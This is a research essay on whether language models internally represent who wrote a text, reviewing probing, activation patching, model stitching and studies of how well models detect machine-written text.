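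So the network inferred a type of author from unlabelled text, and the inferred type influenced its output. But a type of author in this world is only a set of propositions, so the distinction between authorship and style cannot arise. An older experiment that Andreas describes doesn't separate the two either. In a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, a single unit predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value controlled the tone of generated reviews. The unit tracks the attitude the text expresses, whoever is expressing it. Andreas says such findings cover narrow slices of an author's mental state.

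### Belief states in activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues derived in advance what a good predictor's activations should look like. Their training data came from hidden Markov models, which are simple programs that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. A predictor that knows these rules but starts in the middle of the sequence has to work out its position in the cycle. Its belief state is the probability it gives to each position.

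A change in the belief state can matter for later predictions even when it doesn't change the prediction of the next token. Before seeing anything, the predictor gives 0 and 1 equal chances. After seeing "10", it still gives them equal chances, but its belief state now rules out the random bit coming next. Without this information, it would predict worse later. The same should hold for authors, since a sentence may reveal a good deal about who is writing without changing the odds of the next word.

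Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on such processes. One process has three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states, the same procedure did not reproduce it. In a second process, many belief states share the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched the distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the whole belief state, so a probe on one layer would have missed it.

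Each of these networks had been trained on only one process, with at most five hidden states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six ordinary open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters (F, Q and sometimes V) generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. For every pairing of language model and hidden Markov model, a linear probe at the best layer recovered the belief state with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99.

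They also tested whether the models use the belief state. At the last ten positions, they changed the relevant part of the activations to match a different belief, and the models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is good evidence that off-the-shelf language models can infer a hidden state from a text and use it in their predictions.

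But Qwen3.5-9B's output was typically only about as accurate as a predictor that looks at the last three to five letters, even though the model's activations contained more information. Balcells and colleagues also caution that the model may represent some other feature from which a probe can compute the belief state. They add that it is unclear whether the extra information influences predictions beyond the next token.

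Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) connect this work to authors in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. They treat the training data as a mixture of sources, each constant throughout a text, and say that a predictor gradually resolves its uncertainty about "language, genre, author, and attitude". In one experiment, they trained networks to predict coins with many different biases. When such a network is given flips of a fair coin, its predictions get worse at first, because any single result suggests a biased coin, then recover as flips accumulate. A person whose opening sentence happens to sound like a chatbot should cause a similar temporary error.

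None of these experiments used a human and a machine as the two sources. They make it plausible that a network would learn a latent author variable if the variable helped it predict, but finding out whether real models have one requires experiments on real text.

### Matching the predictions without the variable

The main objection is that a network can make a mixture's predictions without computing the mixture. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) write that networks trained in this way "behave as if they had a probabilistic model". *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) treats a language model's predictions as an average over latent concepts but warns that the model may not compute them by averaging.

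The two-author example shows how this could happen. If the word has appeared k times in n words, the odds of a machine author are

2^k × (8/9)^(n−k)

With 20 appearances in 100 words, the odds are about 85 to 1. A network could therefore count appearances and use a learned curve to turn the count into a prediction, with no step that corresponds to a judgement about the author. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes richer cases in which the exact Bayesian prediction depends only on counts of tokens or token pairs in the text.

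A linear probe could not show here whether the model represents P(machine) or only the prediction. The prediction is always 0.10 + 0.10 × P(machine), so if a linear probe can decode one, it can decode the other. The fractal process has the same property, so Balcells and colleagues say that no linear probe can distinguish its belief state from its next-token probabilities.

A model's behaviour also doesn't settle whether it represents author type. When a mixture predictor continues a text itself, its predictions do not drift on average. In the example, the word appears with probability 0.15. If it appears, the next prediction rises to 0.167, and otherwise it falls to 0.147, so the average is still 0.15. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests language models for this property. A model that passed might still be using counts. The test also requires that the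 model cannot distinguish its own output from the data it was given, so a model that represented author type well could fail because it can distinguish them.

Human and machine text differ in many features, though, and a model could continue each style correctly by tracking every feature separately. After several typing errors it would predict more typing errors, and after several semicolons more semicolons, but the errors would never affect its predictions about semicolons. Such a model would produce human-like text after human text and machine-like text after machine text, even though no single variable in it represented the author.

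The table gives the average extra loss, in bits, for a predictor that estimates the rate of each feature from the text so far, starting from the assumption that all rates are equally likely. The last column is for 20 features that are independent once the author is known, each with the same probabilities as the word in the example and 1,000 chances to appear.

| Predictor | One feature, 100 words | One feature, 1,000 words | 20 features, 1,000 words |
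|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on the author | under 1 | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Tracks each feature separately | 2.8 | 4.5 | about 90 |
| Never updates | 1.4 | 14.4 | about 290 |

Tracking the features separately captures most of the gain in long texts. The remaining loss comes from learning 20 rates one by one when a single fact about the author would have determined them all. Training therefore rewards a network for using typing errors to adjust its predictions about semicolons.

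A predictor could learn which features of a text occur together without a central variable for author type, by linking every feature to every other. With 20 features, that takes 190 links, whereas linking each feature to a central variable takes only 20. The smaller number of links is a reason to expect something like an author variable, but it is not conclusive, because large networks have room for many links.

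The design of transformers weakens the argument further. A recurrent network has only its running memory, so it must keep everything from the past that helps predict the future if it is to predict as well as possible. Shai and colleagues think it is much less obvious that a transformer must do the same. A transformer can look back at the earlier text at every position, so it could reassess the evidence for each prediction instead of storing a conclusion. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts one of their processes perfectly, although its activations do not represent the belief states linearly.

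Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested whether an explicit latent variable helps prediction in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* They compared standard transformers with modified ones that had to compress the examples into a short summary before seeing the question. In one task, for example, hidden weights determine how the answers depend on the inputs, so the summary should contain those weights. Other tasks used visual puzzles and data on the effects of switching off genes.

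The modified networks learned to extract the hidden variables, but they generally predicted no better than the standard ones on familiar or new kinds of problem. The problem was in the part of the network that used the summary. When Mittal and colleagues replaced that part with the true rule for computing the answer from the hidden variable, performance on new kinds of problem improved greatly. So a network can have the right variable in decodable form and still use it badly. These networks answered one question at a time and did not learn by predicting text, so the result may not apply to language models.

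According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), transformers trained on constrained random walks first compute a summary of the past and then turn it into a prediction, and the summary is much the same across versions of the task. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that attention, which lets a transformer look back at earlier tokens, makes the network's belief updates differ from the ideal. An author variable in a real transformer might therefore only approximate the probability in the mixture model.

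A central variable for author type and a dense web of links between features of the text can give identical predictions on ordinary text, but they respond differently when someone intervenes on the activations. Changing the central variable from "human" to "machine" should shift the typing errors, the semicolons and the vocabulary together, whereas changing one link in the web should affect only the features it connects.

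## Models that answer badly although the information is there

Asking a model who wrote a text is much easier than changing its activations, and when the answers are bad it is tempting to conclude that the model has no author variable. That conclusion needs the premise that a model which represented author type could report it. Laubrock tested the premise by comparing models' answers with what a probe can read from the states that produce those answers. His preprint covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B) and their post-trained versions. He used three collections of German texts:

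- 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, of which students wrote 61 and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote 239;
- 103 segments from 14 newspaper articles, of which a local journalist wrote 38 and GPT-5.4, working from the same facts, wrote 65;
- 238 summaries of 119 textbook chapters, one by a person and one by ChatGPT for each chapter.

The students' messages had never appeared anywhere, and the journalist's articles had apparently never appeared in digital form, so the models are unlikely to have recognised these texts from training.

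### Probes against answers

Laubrock asked each model in German whether a human or an AI had written each text. The score was the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers, averaged over both orders of the options. He also trained linear probes on each model's hidden state at the last position of the prompt, two thirds of the way up the network. The table gives median d′ values and, for the answers, the range across the six models in brackets.

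| | Chats | News | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Answers, base models | −0.22 (−0.68 to −0.05) | 0.03 (−0.36 to 0.60) | 0.22 (−0.12 to 1.64) |
| Answers, post-trained models, same prompt | −0.71 (−0.81 to 0.28) | −0.21 (−1.01 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.49 to 0.68) |

With so few texts, d′ cannot exceed 3.14 for the news and 3.73 for the summaries, so the probes on the summaries did about as well as the measure allows. When Laubrock shuffled the labels, the probes performed at chance. The models' answers were mostly close to chance, and several were clearly below it.

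The probes largely picked up ordinary vocabulary and style, so they don't show that the models had worked out anything subtle. A classifier that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other two collections. A probe on the average of the input token vectors, before any layer had processed them, reached a d′ of 1.48 on the chats. Still, the states from which the models produced their answers contained this information, and the answers did not reflect it.

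Counting only the models' answers would have hidden most of this information, because in 23 of the 36 combinations of model and text collection, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The base version of OLMo 2 labeled 89% of the chat messages as AI-written when the prompt listed the options in one order, and none when it listed them in the other.

The same is true of the commercial models in the pilot. They labeled few of the AI messages as AI, but the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked the messages better than chance. The AUC was 0.63 to 0.76 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.53 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4.

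### The effect of post-training

On identical prompts, the post-trained model was less sensitive than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change in sensitivity (d′) over the six models was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). Across three wordings of the prompt, the mean change was −0.29. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three wordings, so the decline holds on average but not consistently in individual comparisons.

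The developers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus released copies from every stage of post-training, so Laubrock could see when the change occurred. In most cases it happened during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, for instance, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at this stage and then stayed near zero.

Post-training also changed how the models reacted to background information. Laubrock added a sentence stating that 20% or 80% of the texts in the study came from an AI. For an ideal judge, the log-odds should rise between the two versions by

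ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

for every text. In the base models they rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. In five of the six post-trained models they rose by 3.67 to 10.93, partly because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds to everything. In all six post-trained models, this one sentence moved the score by at least twice the typical spread among texts of the same class. A score that depends so heavily on the framing is a poor guide to what the model has extracted from the text.

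### Locating the change by stitching and patching

To find out which part of the network caused the decline, Laubrock combined the base model with the version after supervised fine-tuning. The method is called model stitching. For Apertus, which has 32 layers, it can go like this:

1. Run the prompt through the first 8 layers of the base model.
2. Pass the resulting states, unchanged, to layers 9 to 32 of the fine-tuned model.
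3. Read the score for the answer, repeat this for every text and compute d′.

The hybrid works because both versions descend from the same weights, and it still predicts ordinary text well. These are the results for the textbook summaries:

| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 (first 8 layers) | −0.01 (first 16 layers) |
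| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 (first 8 layers) | −0.48 (first 6 layers) |

The hybrids judged like the model that supplied their lower layers. If fine-tuning had changed only the last step, which turns a finished judgement into a word, they would have judged like the model that supplied the upper layers. But the Apertus hybrid with a d′ of −0.50 did much worse than either of the models it was made from, so stitching itself also affects the results. On the chat messages, lower layers from the base model removed the effect of fine-tuning, but 8 fine-tuned layers were not enough to produce the effect, and 16 were needed.

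Stitching exchanges the states at every position of the prompt at once. Activation patching is more selective:

1. Run one version of the model, the donor, on the prompt and store its states after some layer, say the 16th.
2. Run the other version, the recipient, on the same prompt up to that layer.
3. Replace the recipient's states with the donor's at chosen positions only, such as the words of the text or the words after it.
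4. Let the recipient finish, and compute d′ from its answers.

At layer 16, exchanging the states at the positions of the text hardly mattered. Exchanging those at the positions after the text, which hold the question and the cue for the answer, transferred the whole difference between the two versions:

| Recipient (donor is the other version) | No exchange | Text exchanged | Positions after the text exchanged |
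|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus, fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2, base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |

The ranges for OLMo 2 cover all 12 layers that Laubrock tried. In Apertus, the states of the text carried between a fifth and two thirds of the difference at several of the lower layers, but in OLMo 2 they carried none of it at any layer.

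Probes gave similar results. Laubrock trained them on one version's states and tested them on the other's. For the chat messages, the loss at the text positions was at most 0.16 of d′. At the last position, where the answer forms, the average loss in the upper third of the network ranged from 0.7 to 1.9 across the three collections. By mid-network, then, supervised fine-tuning had mainly changed what happens between the text and the answer. Patching cannot show which computation caused the difference, because by layer 16 the later positions already contain information from the text.

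### A case that post-training repaired

Nobody else can repeat these measurements, because the articles are confidential, the summaries are under copyright and the students have not consented to publication. The stitching and patching also cover only two models. Laubrock therefore ran the same analyses on public data, with 748 pairs of statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", one true and one false in each pair. The models had to classify each statement as true or false. The highest possible d′ was 4.54.

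| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Apertus base model ranked the statements mostly backwards, although a probe could read the right answer from its state every time. (The figures for the Gemma base models are less reliable, since these models put only about a quarter of their probability or less on the words "True" and "False".)

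The models probably answered badly because their answers didn't account for the word "not". A probe trained on statements without negation had the wrong sign on negated ones, with a d′ of −1.43 in the Apertus base model and −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model. It apparently tracked whether the city and country in a statement belong together. After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe had the right sign in both models.

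Stitching located this repair in the middle layers, mostly between layers 9 and 16. In Apertus, copying the fine-tuned model's layer 10 states after the statement into the base model transferred 96% of the repair. In OLMo 2, the layer 12 states of the statement itself accounted for 82% of the repair, so fine-tuning had changed how that model encodes a negated statement, not just how it uses the encoding.

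This is better evidence against the premise than the authorship results. A probe could not place Bokaro in India by counting words, so it must have drawn on information in the model. When training improved the answers, the probes' accuracy stayed at or near the ceiling, as expected if the information had been there all along.

Post-training has no consistent effect on how well models' answers reflect the information they hold. On plain statements about diverse facts, it changed the answers little in most models. On 1,600 genuine and fake hotel reviews, probes reached a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, while the models' answers reached at most 0.86. Post-training raised the answers' d′ in some models and lowered it in others. The base models had mostly treated positive reviews as genuine.

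### Is the threshold in the wrong place?

A model may rank texts well and still give the same answer to all of them. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that this accounts for most of what other researchers have called hidden knowledge. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems in which it had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. In half of the problems, one edit had made the conclusion invalid. The model answered "YES" every time. Yet the difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, and a probe reached 0.96.

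All the scores lay on the "YES" side of the threshold, on average 4.6 standard deviations above it. When Villuri and colleagues used other problems to choose a new threshold, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Signal detection theory predicts about this much, since an AUC of 0.89 corresponds to a d′ of 1.7, for which the best accuracy is Φ(0.85), or 80%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, bringing the average score to within 0.01 standard deviations of the threshold and accuracy to 82%, while the AUC rose only from 0.88 to 0.89.

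They also offer a way to tell what has gone wrong when the answers are no better than chance. It compares the model's own scores with a probe:

- If the scores rank the cases well, the threshold is misplaced, and moving it is enough.
- If the scores rank them badly but a probe ranks them well, the information is there and the answer does not draw on it.
- If both rank them badly, there is nothing for a linear probe to recover.

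In a puzzle about an ant that makes four to six moves on a grid, the scores had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe had 0.58. The small model evidently could not track the ant, so the method does not find hidden knowledge in every task.

A misplaced threshold explains why some of the models Laubrock tested gave one answer to nearly every text, and it explains much of the contrast between Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and its confidence ratings. It does not explain the d′ values, which do not depend on the threshold. Under Villuri and colleagues' scheme, most of Laubrock's authorship results belong with the cases where the scores rank texts badly and a probe ranks them well.

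Villuri and colleagues also found reversed rankings. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which no change of threshold could correct. They used synthetic problems in English, and their largest model has 8 billion parameters.

The mix of causes probably differs between models. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) divides the gap between a model's answers and the information decodable from its internal state into two parts. A better decision rule applied to the model's own scores would close the first part, while closing the second would require access to the internal state. On one dataset, CREMA-D, the first part was 0.20 and the second 0.06 for Qwen2-Audio, compared with 0.08 and 0.37 for Phi-4-MM.

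### A readout that fits only one kind of text

A judge who has learned the signs of machine writing in news may do worse than chance on chat messages, because the signs can differ between the two. Laubrock's probes, trained on the newspaper segments, ranked the chats backwards, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in the two Gemma models. A word-frequency classifier trained on a separate set of news texts had a d′ of −0.53 on the chats, so the reversal does not come from anything peculiar to language models.

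To test whether such a mismatch could produce reversed answers, Laubrock fine-tuned five versions of the OLMo 2 base model. All five were trained on the same 20,000 conversations from the data that the model's developers had used, and one was trained on nothing else. The other four were also trained on about 2,000 judgements about German news texts, some written by people and some by Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For one of these four, the authorship labels were correct. For another they were random, and for a third they followed a stereotype, with the more formal texts labelled "AI" whoever had written them. The fourth was trained to answer an unrelated question about each text's topic. The table gives the d′ of the answers about authorship.

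| Added judgements | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Question about topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

After training on two thousand correct labels, a model that could not answer the question became near-perfect at judging news and good at judging newspaper segments by a different generator, GPT-5.4. But its answers about chats became worse than chance. Practice with the question cannot explain this, since training on random labels gave the same practice. A probe on the model's states still reached a d′ of 1.32 on the chats, compared with 1.42 before the training, so the model had not lost the information about them.

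To check individual messages, Laubrock then trained a probe on the base model's representations of news texts, before fine-tuning, and used it to score the 300 chats. These scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model fine-tuned on correct labels, but only at 0.04 with those of the model fine-tuned on random labels. Word and character classifiers trained on the same news texts gave scores that correlated less with the correctly trained model's answers, at 0.32 and 0.43 respectively. So fine-tuning seems to have linked the answer to features that the base model already encoded, and the answer kept following those features even where they indicated the wrong one.

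A model can therefore get a negative d′ by applying a fixed set of cues to texts where those cues indicate the opposite class. A negative d′ does not necessarily mean that the model has identified the machine texts and then named the wrong class.

The experiment shows that training data can set the direction of the answers. It doesn't show that ordinary post-training does this, because the version with no added judgements did not reproduce the decline of the official OLMo 2 model, which was trained on about 940,000 conversations. Laubrock also searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and a sample of Apertus's. He found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true in OLMo 2's data and estimates about 2,300 in Apertus's, but he found no requests to judge whether an AI wrote a text. This fits the finding that post-training repaired judgements of truth and impaired judgements of AI authorship,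 though a search for set phrases can miss requests with unusual wording.

### Do the models know what machine text looks like?

Some models may have no idea, or the wrong idea, of how machines write. Laubrock examined how the models' answers about the chats related to 34 properties of the messages. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read prose as signs of AI. But in this collection the human messages contained more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages had more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. He suggests that the models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of AI writing from texts about AI, but he could not test this.

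An obvious explanation for the poor results of models from 2023 is that their training data came mostly from a time when there was little machine text to learn from. In *AI Has an Eye for AI* (June 2026), the blogger n8programs tested models of different ages on 50 human and 50 AI passages, without letting them reason first. The company behind the detector Pangram paid for the computing, and its chief executive suggested the idea. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time. GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored 71% and Claude Opus 4 69%, and the GPT and Claude models of early 2026 exceeded 90%. Qwen's Plus models rose from 55% to 83% between releases two months apart.

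GPT-4's accuracy at telling human from machine text rose from 52% to 85% when the prompt included eight labeled examples, four human and four AI. n8programs concludes that GPT-4 had lacked exposure to machine text, not intelligence.

The figures for GPT-4 do not establish this. They are almost the same as those for Villuri and colleagues' small model, whose accuracy rose from 50% to 82% with four examples. That model had ranked the passages well from the start, and the examples improved its accuracy by moving its threshold. GPT-4 might also have ranked the passages well without examples but called nearly all of them human. Its accuracy cannot show whether it did, but its AUC without examples could.

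Other evidence suggests that the older models did rank texts badly. Yuan and colleagues, whose university study used other texts, found a similar rise in accuracy from the oldest models to those of 2026, with the models of 2024–25 in between at 60.5%. They also report both kinds of error, which allows a rough estimate of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of machine texts caught) − z(share of human texts flagged)

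| Models | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and early 2024 | 17% | 13.0% | 0.2 |
| 2024–25 | 57% | 36.5% | 0.5 |
| 2026 | 91% | 3.6% | 3.1 |

The oldest models called most texts human, so their threshold for calling a text machine-written was high. But they flagged 13% of human texts and only 17% of machine texts, whereas a judge with a d′ of 2 and the same false-alarm rate would catch about 81% of machine texts. Averaging over models with different thresholds makes these estimates of d′ somewhat too low, and the oldest group has only two members, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and Mixtral 8×22B. Testing models on pairs of texts avoids the threshold problem more directly. On the pairs of conversations in Hager and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4 did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 did much better than chance.

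Both studies confirm that newer models detect machine text much better, and that a misplaced threshold was not the older models' only problem. Neither study isolates the cause. Models of 2026 have seen more machine text than GPT-4 had, but they are also more capable in general, and they may have seen some of the test passages. One result from n8programs supports exposure to machine text as the explanation. On 1,526 harder passages that Qwen 3.7 Plus had misclassified twice, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% without examples and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9%. With eight human and eight machine examples, they scored 96.2% and 93.8%. Since 16 labelled passages mostly closed the gap, it probably had more to do with knowing the signs of machine text than with general ability.

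Models are not reliably better at recognising their own texts than those of other models. Yuan and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on its own texts with its accuracy on texts by other models of the same generation. Four models were significantly more accurate on their own texts, three were significantly less accurate, and the other eight showed no clear difference. DeepSeek-V3 was 8 percentage points less accurate on its own texts. A model can evidently produce a style without having learned that the style indicates machine authorship.

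Labelled examples helped Laubrock's models less than they helped GPT-4. Giving the models sixteen examples clearly raised d′ on the chats in 8 of 11 model versions, but the post-trained Gemma 3 4B still reached only −0.27, against 0.48 for its base model. So these models also misinterpreted the signs, which the examples partly corrected, but the harm from post-training remained. Whether larger models have this problem is unknown, because Laubrock's interventions require open weights and he used them only on models with at most 12 billion parameters.

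No single explanation fits all the failures. A high threshold and poor knowledge of machine text are both likely explanations for the 2023 models. For Laubrock's small open models, the best-supported explanation is that their answers rely on cues that do not suit the texts. In all these cases, a model could have an author variable and still answer badly.

### What a weak score should do to one's credence

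A weak score can still be some evidence against an author variable. Suppose someone thinks it 60% likely that a certain model has one. She expects weak answers with a probability of 0.6 if it does, since the variable may not reach the answer, and with a probability of 0.9 if it does not. (The second figure is below 1 because a model can also detect machine text from surface features.) She then sees weak answers. By Bayes' rule, her new credence is

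(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 50%

The inputs are invented, but the size of the change depends only on the starting credence and the likelihood ratio, here 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. The 0.6 is the probability that a model with an author variable would answer badly. Someone who accepted the argument from failure to absence would have to replace it with 0, and her credence would drop to zero. If she instead set it at 0.85, which is not absurd for a small post-trained model, her credence would fall only to 59%.

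A second weak score would lower 50% to 40% if it were independent of the first. Asking the same model a reworded question does not produce an independent score. In Laubrock's experiments, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 ranked the chats backwards with all three wordings, presumably for the same reason each time.

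## What successful decoding does and does not show

Strong scores can move a credence even less than weak ones. Suppose the same person, still 60% confident that a model has an author variable, learns that a probe on its states sorts human from machine text almost perfectly. If the model has the variable, she would expect this with a probability of 0.99. If it doesn't, she should still expect it with a probability of perhaps 0.95, because the states also carry vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length, which usually suffice to sort the texts. Her new credence is

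(0.6 × 0.99) / (0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.594 / 0.974 ≈ 61%

The result would be stronger evidence of an author variable if a model without one would probably have failed the test. For instance, a probe that had only learned the vocabulary of machine-written English should do badly on Russian.

### A shared direction for machine text

In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba and colleagues tried such transfers on four benchmarks with four subsets each. They trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B's states for 1,500 texts per subset. On 500 other texts from the same subset, the probes matched or beat all 16 rival detectors, with AUCs between 0.90 and 1.00. The researchers then tested each probe on the other subsets of its benchmark, against the four strongest rivals that also learn from labelled texts. The table gives the average AUC for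 each benchmark, using the best rival for each subset.

| Benchmark | What changes between training and test | Probes | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | Domain, such as Reddit posts or scientific writing | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| MultiSocial | Language (English, German, Russian, Chinese) | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| RAID | Model that generated the text | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| TSM | Task, such as summarising or changing the style | 0.89 | 0.79 |

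The paper's headline gain of 11 AUC points is near the top of the range of 0.4 to 11.9, and the average gain is 5.7 points. The probes came close to their best performance on familiar text after training on only 10 to 100 labelled examples.

Quaremba and colleagues attribute the transfer to a direction that the datasets share. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of the network's states, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). In the middle of the network, the probes' directions were highly similar within each benchmark and moderately similar across benchmarks. Quaremba and colleagues call the property this direction tracks "machineness" and regard it as a matter of degree. The probes were trained only on texts labelled human or machine, but they gave human texts higher scores the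 more heavily an AI had edited them. A measure of style would behave like this, but so might an estimate of the probability that a machine chose the words.

They also offer a geometric reason why a flat boundary can separate the two kinds of text. The states of machine texts are less varied than those of human texts. One of their measures is the effective rank, which estimates over how many directions a collection of states is spread:

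effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the i-th direction's share of the total spread. Two directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. Machine texts had lower effective rank and entropy, and their states lined up more strongly with a few dominant directions.

This account is incomplete, because a difference in spread does not by itself allow a flat boundary to separate the two groups. If the machine texts formed a thin disc through the middle of a round cloud of human texts, they would have the lower effective rank, but no flat surface could separate them from the human texts. The centres of the two groups must also lie apart, and the measures of spread do not explain why they do. These measures also describe whole collections of texts. A network processing a single passage cannot measure how widely other passages scatter,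 so it cannot be using the low effective rank of machine text itself to identify the author.

### Why a probe may transfer in one study and reverse in another

Probes that Laubrock trained on newspaper segments ranked chat messages backwards, which is hard to reconcile with a single direction for machine text. The newspaper and chat directions had a cosine of about −0.2. Probes trained on the chats ranked the newspaper segments correctly but weakly, with a median d′ of 0.37 to 0.87.

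The language of the texts doesn't explain the difference between the studies, because all of Laubrock's texts were German, and Quaremba and colleagues' probes transferred to and from German.

Text length is a better candidate explanation for the reversal, because the chat messages had only 25 words, but two results count against it. Quaremba and colleagues' probes reached an AUC of 0.97 on scientific writing with just 125 characters, so short texts can carry enough evidence. A probe trained on long texts might still fail on short ones, but Laubrock found the same reversal when he trained a probe on a separate set of news texts cut to 25, 80 or 150 words, which had a d′ of −0.44 on the chats.

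The generators also differed, but that is probably not the main cause of the reversal. The reversal occurred with both sets of news, even though different models wrote their machine texts, and the probes in the other study transferred well between generators.

Imitation is a more promising explanation for the reversal between newspaper and chats. For many of the chat messages, the generators received other messages by the same student as a style model, then revised the result after students pointed out what still sounded like AI. A good imitator removes the usual marks of machine text and leaves only its errors about the person it imitates. It may be too casual when it imitates a formal writer and too careful when it imitates a casual one. By Laubrock's measure of formality, the machine texts were less formal than the human texts in the chats and the newspaper segments (AUC 0.40 and 0.39),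 but more formal in the textbook summaries (0.70). Formality can't explain the reversal between newspaper and chats, because the machine texts were less formal in both, but other features may change direction between them.

Benchmark design also favours transfer. RAID's four generator subsets cover the same range of domains, and DetectRL's four domains contain texts by several models with the same kinds of alteration. Each transfer therefore changes one factor and keeps much else the same, whereas moving from Laubrock's newspaper texts to his chats changes the genre, prompts and revisions together. Quaremba and colleagues only compared the directions and did not test their probes on texts from a different benchmark. Moderate cosines between directions are weak evidence when a network's states concentrate along a few directions. In one of Laubrock's comparisons inside OLMo 2, the cosine bound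 for 95% of random directions was as high as 0.43.

Much of the prose that assistants write on request may share a direction in the network's activations, while careful imitations need not follow it. That would count against interpreting the direction as author type, because an author variable should still have the value "machine" for any imitation the network had identified as machine-written. But a probe learns whatever best separates its training texts, so it might have missed an author variable that the network also has.

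### What to compare a probe's score with

Laubrock cites Hewitt and Liang (2019), *Designing and interpreting probes with control tasks*, and Elazar and colleagues (2021), *Amnesic probing*, for the point that a probe shows what someone can decode, not what the model uses. Control tasks address an even more basic worry, that a probe may owe its success to its own training. A linear probe separates texts with a flat boundary, and in d dimensions such a boundary can split d + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels. Llama-3-8B's states have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe could fit any labelling of 1,500 training texts.

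In a control task, the researcher trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. For authorship, she could take texts on 50 topics, toss a coin for each topic, and label all its texts "heads" or "tails" regardless of who wrote them. She would then test the probe on new texts about the same topics. If probes scored 95% on authorship and 60% on the coin tosses, authorship would be easier to decode from the model's states than an arbitrary grouping. If they scored 95% and 93%, probes could decode almost any grouping from the states, so the authorship score would be weak evidence that the model represents authors.

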